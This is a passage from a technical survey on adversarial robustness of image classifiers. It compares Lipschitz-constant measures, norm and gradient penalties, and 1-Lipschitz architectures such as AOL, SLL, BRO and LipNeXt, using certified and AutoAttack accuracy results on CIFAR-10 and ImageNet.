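Croce and colleagues repeated the measurement on models from RobustBench, whose robust accuracies come from AutoAttack. They averaged over 256 images, used 50 search steps instead of ten, and let both points of each pair move within the ball. Among networks with the same architecture, the naturally trained one was the least smooth at every layer. Across a larger set with different architectures, they found "a clear relationship" between the local constant and robust accuracy. They plot this for selected models but don't give a coefficient, so the result is hard to compare with the figures above.

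They also tried to remove the effect of scale by rescaling each output vector to length 1 before comparing it with others, so that only changes in direction counted. By this measure, the robust networks were all within the same order of magnitude at every layer. In the original measure, the two most robust networks had been the smoothest at the output but among the steepest in their middle layers, possibly because they used a different activation function. So part of the original variation between robust networks had little to do with robustness.

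Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the architecture, training method, optimiser, batch size and amount of data. They note that Yang and colleagues drew their conclusions from fewer than 20 models. They tested each network with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and compared the results with more than a dozen measures, including the local Lipschitz constant at the training images.

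They mainly studied the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on new ones. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.23 between the local constant and the gap, so steeper networks tended to have slightly smaller gaps. This doesn't make steepness an advantage, because a network that fails under attack even on its training images has no gap. Within groups of networks trained with the same number of attack steps, the correlation averaged −0.01.

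Kim and colleagues warn about Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole collection disappears or reverses within its groups. The drop from 0.69 to 0.11 in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results looks similar. Kim and colleagues do report that the local constant predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap. Yang and colleagues had suspected that smoothness itself harms generalization, but Kim and colleagues found no sign of this.

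The product of the layers' spectral norms, the standard Lipschitz bound, did no better. Its overall correlation with the gap was −0.13, and the correlation wasn't strong under any of the conditions tested. Such products also depend heavily on architecture. A similar product uses each layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of its summed squared weights. The logarithm of that product was roughly 50 to 100 for an 18-layer network and 140 to 200 for a 28-layer one, so using it to compare the two architectures would mostly compare their size.

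More recent comparisons are smaller. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses proved upper bounds on local constants, which gradient masking can't make falsely low. It compares an ordinary network with one trained to have small derivatives, at radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The second network had lower average bounds and failed less often under attack at every radius. In the pair of CIFAR-10 networks from Newhouse and colleagues, the one with the lower bound was also more robust. But each comparison has only two networks, so any property that differs between them would correlate perfectly with robustness.

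The 2026 experiment by Chiron and colleagues is more informative because it varies the Lipschitz bound itself and uses AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate bound. A rank correlation would partly obscure this pattern because it measures only whether accuracy tends to rise or fall as the bound increases.

A better test would divide each image's margin by its local Lipschitz constant and check how well this ratio predicts whether AutoAttack fools the network on that image. This would remove the effect of scale and avoid averaging over images. Yang and colleagues don't report margins, and Kim and colleagues treat margins and local constants as separate measures.

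### Adversarial training in 2026

The networks in Yang and colleagues' study are far less robust than today's best. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network reached 52.3% with dropout, under a weak attack. The best networks now do much better at the same radius, even under AutoAttack:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
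| Original TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Best on RobustBench in 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| Best in Bunzel's 2026 survey | 93.6% | 75.3% |

According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues scores 70.69% on the same leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks it fifth, so only a few networks score much above 70%. Robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel's conventionally trained reference network correctly classifies 99.44% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about six percentage points more than the most robust network. He finds a substantial loss of accuracy on these images even between networks with the same architecture.

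Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data. Croce and colleagues found in 2021 that the best entries were still variants of PGD training and TRADES, with additions such as extra images, early stopping and averaging the weights over training. An 18-layer network with extra training data reached 57.7% robust accuracy on their leaderboard.

Without extra data, networks of that size have improved very little. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a method from 2020 at 50.09% under AutoAttack and one from 2023 at 49.40%. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported 50.45% for an 18-layer network. Its method mainly improves speed and reliability. It uses fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking each image with very few gradient steps. Networks trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness partway through training,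 a failure called catastrophic overfitting. This happened in half of the runs with the basic version of the method, but in none of four runs with an added safeguard.

None of this establishes whether smoother networks near the top of the leaderboard are more robust. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this in 2023, with more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but they again studied the generalization gap rather than robust accuracy itself. The local Lipschitz constant is not among the measures they name as reliable on all three datasets, which are the average loss, the margin between predicted probabilities, and the norm of the gradient with respect to the image.

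## Does shrinking a network's layer norms make it more robust?

Shrinking a network's layer norms usually doesn't make it much more robust, and strong penalties on the norms tend to make it less robust. Penalties on the gradient of the loss, or on the margin relative to the Lipschitz bound, have done better, though much of the evidence comes from attacks weaker than AutoAttack.

### What each method changes

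A weight matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches changes in different directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues compare several methods by what they do to these values. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5:

| Method | What it does | Singular values afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay | multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 (here 0.9) | 2.7, 0.9, 0.45 |
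| Spectral-norm penalty | shrinks only the largest singular value (here by 10%) | 2.7, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalization | divides the matrix by its spectral norm | 1, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Singular value clipping | lowers any value above a limit (here 1.5) to that limit | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Parseval training | pulls every value towards 1 | 1, 1, 1 after many steps |

Weight decay and the spectral-norm penalty shrink the weights while the rest of training keeps increasing them, so the final norm depends on the balance between the two. Suppose that at each step, weight decay reduces a matrix's norm w by a fraction λη, and the optimiser then adds at most η. The norm stops growing when w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ. Weight decay therefore guarantees a limit on the norm with Muon, whose updates have a known maximum norm, but not with the more common AdamW optimiser.

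Parseval training makes a small correction after each step, replacing the weight matrix W with (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW. This changes a singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which moves it toward 1. Residual blocks take a weighted average of their inputs instead of a sum, which keeps a block 1-Lipschitz if its parts are.

Liang and Huang proposed another method, norm decay, which adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the training loss. In each layer, the ℓ∞ penalty acts only on the row with the largest sum of absolute weights, pulling each weight in it towards zero at the same rate. That row may change from one step to the next, so they smooth the penalty's gradient over several steps.

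### Why early papers expected robustness

*Parseval Networks* bases its case on the loss. Cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the ℓ2 change in the logits. If K is a Lipschitz bound for the logits, then for attacks of size ε

average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + √2 · K · ε

The product of the layer norms is one possible K, so shrinking the norms lowers the last term. At the usual radius of 36/255, that term is 0.2 for K = 1 and 20 for K = 100. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so a limit of 20 is useless. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a smaller K helps. Shrinking the norms can raise the clean loss, and the loss under attack may already be far below the limit.

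The paper tested its networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. When the perturbation's norm was about 1% of the image's, Parseval training raised accuracy on the attacked images from 76.6% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100. It also slightly raised clean accuracy.

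Parseval training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about two points when the perturbation's norm was about 2.2% of the image's, and a version without the weighted averages did worse than the ordinary network (61.4% against 67.2%). On CIFAR-100, adding Parseval training to adversarial training lowered accuracy at this perturbation size from 51.8% to 39.6%. FGSM is also a weak attack, so even the gains may not persist against an attack that takes many steps.

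### Four architectures under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang ran a more demanding test. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, singular value clipping and both forms of norm decay, at four strengths each. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 or 4/255 in ℓ∞, robust accuracy was close to zero whatever the penalty. They therefore compared the networks at 1/255, a single brightness step per colour value:

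| Penalty | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX-200MF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% | 37.0% | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| Weight decay, 0.01 | 56.3% | 28.2% | 23.5% | 23.7% |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 0.01 | 56.5% | 24.5% | 33.6% | 29.2% |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, 0.01 | 56.9% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 23.2% |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 48.8% | 35.2% | 30.5% | 27.7% |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 54.1% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
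| Best of all 16 settings | 62.5% | 43.2% | 38.2% | 34.3% |

The strongest setting of each method in this comparison (0.01 for the decay methods and 0.5 for clipping) lowered robust accuracy in all four networks. For ResNet-18, the strongest weight decay lowered it by about 9 percentage points and the strongest ℓ∞ norm decay by 17. Yet the strongest weight decay raised clean accuracy in every network.

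Milder settings sometimes helped. Of the 64 combinations of network and setting, 22 gave higher robust accuracy than no penalty, most by less than three percentage points. The largest gain was for ResNet-18 with clipping at 1.5, from 37.0% to 43.2%. In a further test, clipping the same network at 0.1 gave 44.1%, so tighter control doesn't always lower robustness. Each setting has only one figure, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

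Even the largest gain is small compared with the difference between architectures. Without any penalty, VGG-11 is 23 points more robust than ResNet-18. The gain is also small compared with the effect of adversarial training, since Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.0% accuracy at a radius eight times as large.

Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the weights leaves a network less freedom to be smooth around the images, so training reduces local smoothness to maintain clean accuracy. This is plausible, but their results can't confirm it because they measured layer norms, not local Lipschitz constants.

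They left out Parseval training because it works on a reshaped version of each convolution, whose norm may differ from the layer's. Leaving it out seems too strict, because *Parseval Networks* rescales each convolution's output to allow for the difference.

They trained each of the same four architectures with PGD training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which pulls the logits for an image and its perturbed copy together. The adversarially trained networks had layer norms as large as those of ordinary networks, or larger, and the ℓ∞ norms were especially large in the robust ResNet-18 and SENet-18. Adversarial training can therefore make a network robust without making its layer norms small. The comparison doesn't show whether limiting the norms of those robust networks would have helped them.

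### Batch normalization can cancel the penalty

Many image classifiers follow each convolution with batch normalization, which divides each output by its standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned number γ. Both numbers are fixed after training, so the layer just multiplies each output by γ/σ and adds a constant.

If a penalty halves all the weights in the convolution, the convolution's outputs halve, so σ halves and γ/σ doubles. The convolution and the normalization together still compute the same function, so the network's Lipschitz constant hasn't changed even though the convolution's norm has halved.

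This happened in some of Liang and Huang's networks, where the normalization factors grew enormously as the penalties shrank the convolutions. They repeated the norm decay experiments with these factors limited to 5. The best robust accuracy was 64.9% for VGG-11 and 39.6% for ResNet-18, slightly higher than without a penalty, but SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF still did worse than without one. They took this as further evidence that controlling norms doesn't work.

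But a limit of 5 per layer is loose. Ten such layers in a row could still multiply a change by almost ten million, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the whole network has a small constant. When Chiron and colleagues lowered the bound of a whole network, accuracy under AutoAttack did improve, up to a point.

In *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) looked at four papers that use layer norms to control the Lipschitz constant, including *Parseval Networks*, and found that only one accounted for batch normalization. In their own networks, the product of the layer norms was between 10¹² and 10²³. The steepest slope they found at the test images, for an undefended 34-layer network, was 13.7. Because the product is so much larger than the actual slopes, a penalty can reduce it greatly without making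 the network any smoother near the images.

The two CIFAR-10 networks from Newhouse and colleagues have only ReLUs between their weight matrices, so nothing can cancel a limit on the matrices' norms. The network with the smaller Lipschitz bound was more robust. Its average probability for the correct class was lower at the start, but fell much more slowly as the attack grew.

### Shrinking the margin along with the constant

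A penalty can also lower a network's true Lipschitz constant without making it more robust. In a ReLU network with ten weight matrices and no biases, multiplying every weight by 0.9 multiplies all the logits by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The Lipschitz constant and every margin fall by the same 65%, so the network is no more robust. Cross-entropy discourages small logits, but a strong enough penalty outweighs it.

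*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* discusses this problem and tests a penalty that may be subject to it. The penalty applies to the layers that turn an image into a list of features. It adds random noise to each training image and raises the loss if the features move by more than 0.032 times the length of the noise. The paper notes that a tighter limit also brings the features of different classes closer together, so the certified radius is a ratio of two numbers that both shrink.

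The researchers measured the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method, needed to flip a label. With a final layer that picks the class whose stored example has the most similar features, the penalty raised this average from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but left it at 0.194 on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary final layer, the researchers report almost no benefit beyond MNIST, but also mention gains against small attacks on CIFAR-10. Strengthening the penalty on CIFAR-10 mainly reduced accuracy. Raising its weight from 1 to 100 cut the average stretching of the noise from 0.200 to 0.034, but clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.0%.

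Random noise is also a poor way to find steep directions. If a network responds to only one direction out of 3,072, it stretches a random change about 1/55 as much as a change in that direction. Such a network could therefore meet the limit of 0.032 on typical noise and still have a slope of about 1.8 in that direction for an attacker to use.

The researchers also report that in early runs they mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximizes, an error anyone testing such a penalty could make. Including the penalty steered the attack away from changes that fool the network, so the network looked much more robust than it was.

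### Penalising the gradient of the loss

Instead of the weights, one can penalise how steeply the loss rises around each image. This takes the whole network into account, including batch normalization. A small step of length ε in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ε times its gradient norm. One-step adversarial training is therefore roughly the same as adding ε times the average gradient norm to the loss. Finlay and colleagues add a further penalty on the largest gradient norm in each batch, since a Lipschitz constant is a maximum. They tested a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 PGD attack:

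| Training | Error under attack at 0.1 | Median distance to an adversarial example | Largest loss gradient at test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 0.09 | 85.2 |
| One-step adversarial, ℓ∞ | 24.6% | 0.18 | 35.8 |
| One-step adversarial, ℓ2 | 13.5% | 0.30 | 32.1 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, gradient penalty and tanh layer | 12.1% | 0.56 | 9.2 |

All four networks had a clean error of about 4%, so the extra robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy. The last row also includes a tanh layer that limits the size of the logits, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient penalty. A tanh layer can also flatten gradients, which weakens gradient-based attacks like PGD and can make a network look more robust than it is. Finlay and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and PGD was stronger on every network, which is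 some evidence that flattened gradients don't explain the improvement. AutoAttack didn't exist yet, so they couldn't test the networks against it.

Penalties on the loss gradient have a weakness of their own, because very large logits also make the gradient small. With two classes, a margin m whose own gradient norm is g gives a loss gradient of

g / (1 + e^m)

If m = 1.4 and g = 10, the loss gradient is about 2.0. Multiplying the logits by 5 gives m = 7 and g = 50, and the loss gradient falls to 0.046. This makes the penalty 43 times smaller without moving the decision boundary.

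The same effect can distort estimates of robustness. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* estimates the distance to an adversarial example by subtracting the image's current loss from the loss at which the label flips, then dividing the difference by the gradient norm. If the classifier in the example above is linear, the rescaling leaves the true distance at 0.14 but raises the estimate from 0.24 to 15.

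A gradient penalty also constrains the loss only very close to the image, while an attacker can move further away. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, gradient regularization reached only about half the robust accuracy of multi-step adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found a similar pattern for a different training penalty, on networks with more than 99.4% clean accuracy. A network trained with 40-step PGD overtook the penalized one at a relative ℓ2 radius between 0.012 and 0.014. At a radius of 0.150, the PGD-trained network was ahead by up to 15.7 points.

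### Rewarding the margin relative to the constant

Luo and colleagues sort Lipschitz penalties by whether they act on weights, gradients, activations or the margins between classes. Penalties on the margin can avoid the scaling problem by using the certified radius, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo Nets put the radius into the loss indirectly, by adding an allowance to the logits. The 2023 work that introduced LipLT, the cheap improvement on the product bound, rewards the radius itself. In the pair form, the radius is the smallest ratio r_j = (z_c − z_j)/K_cj between the correct class c and any rival j. A plain minimum would respond only to the nearest rival, so the method uses a smooth version:

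R = −(1/t) · ln(Σ e^(−t·r_j))

where the sum runs over all rivals j. Suppose two rivals have ratios of 0.30 and 0.32 and the others are far away. With t = 10, R is about 0.24, and with t = 100 it is about 0.299. R is never larger than the true minimum, so it doesn't overstate the certified radius, and raising it pushes both nearby rivals away.

The training loss gives more weight to images with a small radius, because they are the easiest to attack. But moving the boundary away from one image may bring it closer to another.

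A tighter Lipschitz bound can enlarge the certified radius without making the network more robust, so accuracy under attack is a better test of such a loss. By that test, Lipschitz-margin training made Tsuzuku and colleagues' house-number classifier more robust, although their attack was also older than AutoAttack.

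## How robust are networks built to be 1-Lipschitz?

LipNeXt is the strongest 1-Lipschitz network so far, with 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Other 1-Lipschitz networks do much worse, mostly because of differences in training loss, amount of data and network size.

### Orthogonal layers

If no layer stretches a change by a factor of more than 1, the product bound for the whole network is at most 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but it also shrinks changes in every direction that the original matrix stretched by less than that norm. After several such layers, most changes have almost vanished, so the logits barely differ between images and the margins are tiny. An orthogonal matrix W avoids this because WᵀW = I, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector.

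An ordinary training step would destroy this property. Most designs therefore let the optimiser change an unconstrained matrix V and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Two common formulas start from A = V − Vᵀ:

- the Cayley transform, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- the matrix exponential, W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the Cayley transform gives a rotation of 90° and the exponential gives a rotation of one radian, about 57°. Both rotations preserve lengths. However, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as reflections.

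Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build their BRO layer from reflections instead:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

W flips the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 0), W turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₁, x₂). V has fewer columns than rows, so the matrix to invert is small and the layer takes fairly little compute.

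Convolutions are harder, because making each kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. The Cayley and BRO layers use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate small matrix multiplication for each frequency, then make each of those matrices orthogonal. SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) applies the exponential series to the convolution itself.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

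The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) only rescales the columns of V. It divides column i by the square root of the sum of |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ over all j, which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. If V has two columns at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1, AOL gives both columns length 1, so the layer becomes exactly orthogonal. Dividing V by its spectral norm would instead leave lengths of 1 and 0.33.

If the columns aren't at right angles, an AOL layer shortens some inputs. For two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.5, its singular values are 1 and 0.58. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove that AOL's scaling brings the matrix as close to orthogonal as any scaling that relies on the same kind of guarantee. In practice, training pushes the columns towards right angles.

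The same paper introduces SLL, a residual layer that uses a similar scaling:

h(x) = x − 2W · T⁻¹ · ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, which makes h 1-Lipschitz. An earlier layer, CPL, is the special case in which every diagonal entry of T is the squared spectral norm of W.

For a single input with W = T = 1 and b = 0, the SLL layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|. A plain stack of ReLU layers can't compute this function with an ℓ∞ product bound below 2, so the residual connection removes that limitation. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

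### Activations that keep changes intact

ReLU never enlarges a change, but it removes any change to a neuron that is off. If half the neurons in each layer are off, a change spread evenly over the layer shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, and by a factor of 32 after ten layers. The bound is still 1, but the network's slopes around the images may be much smaller, in which case the certified radii are smaller than the changes it can withstand.

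GroupSort avoids this by sorting the neurons' values in small groups. The version that sorts pairs is called MinMax or MaxMin. Sorting only rearranges the values, so a small change to its input produces a change of the same length in its output.

If every weight matrix is square and orthogonal and every activation function sorts its inputs, the network's Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices at every input. The Jacobian is then orthogonal too, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the product bound is exact. In ordinary deep networks, the bound is often far too high. It is still somewhat loose for real 1-Lipschitz networks, because they reduce thousands of pixel values to a few logits and can't preserve every change in the input.

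### One block of LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses neither convolutions nor attention. Its input to each block is a grid of positions, with a list of numbers called channels at each position. A block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all its channels. Later steps can use this to tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
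3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one position up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right. Values that leave the grid at one edge come back in at the opposite edge. The other three-quarters of the channels stay where they are.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

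The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs exactly, and the fifth can't increase it. After the last block, the network takes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz, and a final linear layer computes the logits.

Only the shift moves information between positions. Without it, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 drops from 73.2% to 53.6%. The shift replaces a convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

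The absolute value works much like MinMax. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45° gives (−2, 4)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives (3, 1), the sorted pair. LipNeXt can learn these rotations because it has orthogonal matrices on both sides of the activation.

LipNeXt also has no unconstrained matrix V. Its optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix, which keeps it orthogonal. Because Δ is small, the first few terms of the exponential series approximate exp(Δ) closely. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, I + Δ + Δ²/2 stretches a vector by only about one part in ten million. These errors build up over many steps, so the method resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

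### When the bound isn't really 1

Small numerical errors can invalidate the certificates. The original code for SLL added 0.000001 to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the layers were no longer 1-Lipschitz. After Kai Hu noticed this, Araujo and colleagues published corrected figures, in which their largest network's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 fell from 27.3% to 21.5%.

SOC cuts off the exponential series after a fixed number of terms, and Lai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can raise a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. They also found that LOT, another orthogonal layer, can lose its orthogonality because it computes a matrix square root by successive approximation; BRO uses no such approximation.

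LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that LipNeXt's bound therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. For methods that estimate spectral norms, the paper recommends Gram iteration. This method approaches the norm from above, so stopping early gives a bound that is too high instead of too low.

### The same bound, different certificates

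Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. All of these results are without generated training images:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
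| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (corrected) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LiResNet is the exception in this table because its design does not fix its Lipschitz bound at 1. Its training procedure estimates each block's Lipschitz constant with power iteration and adds a penalty on the product of these estimates to the loss. Its certificates use the bound reached at the end of training.

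AOL is three points less accurate than Cayley on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 is 49.0%, compared with 32.1% for Cayley. Both networks have a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the bound can't explain the difference in certified accuracy. AOL has more certified images because it reaches the required margin of about 0.6 more often.

The type of layer doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Lai and colleagues tested several methods, including Cayley, SOC, SLL and BRO, in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. All of them reached a certified accuracy between 52.2% and 54.5% at 108/255. Cayley scored 54.3%, slightly more than SLL's 53.3%, although it is 15 points behind SLL in the table above. Penalising the bound, as LiResNet does, gave 54.2%.

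### Accuracy or wide margins

The training loss has a large effect on a 1-Lipschitz network because the network can't lower the loss just by scaling up its logits. A common choice is cross-entropy that subtracts an offset m from the correct class's logit, then divides all the logits by a temperature t. The offset pushes the network toward wider margins, as in Lipschitz-margin training, and the temperature controls how much images that already have a wide margin influence training.

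With two classes and no offset, an image with margin M influences training in proportion to

1 / (1 + e^(M/t))

Suppose a network misclassifies one image, with a margin of −0.2, and correctly classifies another, with a margin of 0.2. At temperature t = 1, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the correctly classified image influences training almost as much as the misclassified one. At t = 0.02, the weights are almost 1 and 0.00005, so training concentrates on the misclassified image. A low temperature therefore favours clean accuracy, while a high one favours wide margins.

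Most software sets the temperature t to 1 by default. *Pay attention to your loss* argues that this default is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks are considered inaccurate. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small convolutional network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, without batch normalization or residual connections. Béthune and colleagues also trained networks of 0.4 million parameters with three different losses, varying the settings of each, and found that higher clean accuracy came with lower robust accuracy.

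At very high temperatures, training approaches the function with the largest average certificate, which can be barely more accurate than guessing. Dividing the logits by t has the same effect as multiplying the Lipschitz bound by 1/t, so Chiron and colleagues' networks, with bounds from 1 to 128, show the same trade-off.

Prach and Lampert trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that divides the logits by their own standard deviation plus a constant. With the constant at 0, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. With the constant at 0.1, it reached 76.8% and 61.7%. When the constant is 0, the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so the network's true slopes may be far below 1 and its certificates correspondingly too small. An attacker therefore might not be able to fool the network on every image, despite the 0.0%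 certified accuracy, and Prach and Lampert don't report an attack on it.

The best offset depends on the radius. When Araujo and colleagues doubled it for their largest SLL network, certified accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.6% at radius 1 but fell from 65.7% to 64.6% at 36/255, and clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%. The certified figures are too high because they come from the faulty code, but the direction of the changes is probably right. AOL fits the same pattern in the table, with low clean accuracy and the best result at 108/255.

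The smaller LipNeXt network beats Cayley, SOC and CPL on unaltered images and at every radius, so it improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness instead of just exchanging one for the other. Changing the loss therefore doesn't explain all of the difference.

### Size, data and overfitting

Without extra data, making LipNeXt four times as large raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowered it at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that with further scaling, clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones.

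Images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reduce the problem:

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 million parameters, no generated images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million parameters, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

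For the same network, the generated images add 3 points of clean accuracy and almost 12 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. Doubling the network's size adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at 108/255. More data seems to help most with robustness at larger radii.

These images contain information from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. According to Prach and Lampert, their creators generated a million images and filtered them with a model trained on 940 million other images. Prach and Lampert also trained on up to a million generated images, and found that the gains eventually shrank when the network stayed the same size.

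In experiments, 1-Lipschitz networks gained little from convolutions, which are a large advantage in ordinary image classification. After long enough training, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network had about the same certified accuracy as a convolutional one.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is much harder, with larger photographs and a thousand classes. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two radii:

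| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, 86 million parameters | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

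At radius 36/255, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that is more than 20 times smaller but was trained with generated images. LipNeXt used none on ImageNet, so it might improve with them. At radius 1, LipNeXt is 8 points ahead of LiResNet, but more than three-quarters of the test images have no certificate for the correct class.

Widening LipNeXt kept improving its certified accuracy, which rose at radius 1 from 22.9% with 1,024 channels to 30.0% with 4,096 on a subset of 400 classes. Adding blocks stopped helping at about 64. Training such large networks is practical because their operations are simple. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, while the 86-million-parameter BRONet takes 10.5 minutes, partly because its Fourier transforms require complex numbers.

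LipNeXt is the newest image classifier in *Lipschitz Thinking*'s October 2026 review. According to the review, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Attacks on certified networks

A gap between clean and certified accuracy can mean either that attacks succeed or that the certificates are too small. Araujo and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their SLL networks, which makes it possible to separate the two. The table divides the CIFAR-10 test images into four groups for their largest network:

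| ℓ2 radius | Wrong without an attack | Fooled by AutoAttack | Neither fooled nor certified | Certified and correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | 26.7% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 64.6% |
| 72/255 | 26.7% | 7.9% | 9.6% | 55.8% |
| 108/255 | 26.7% | 13.1% | 12.9% | 47.3% |
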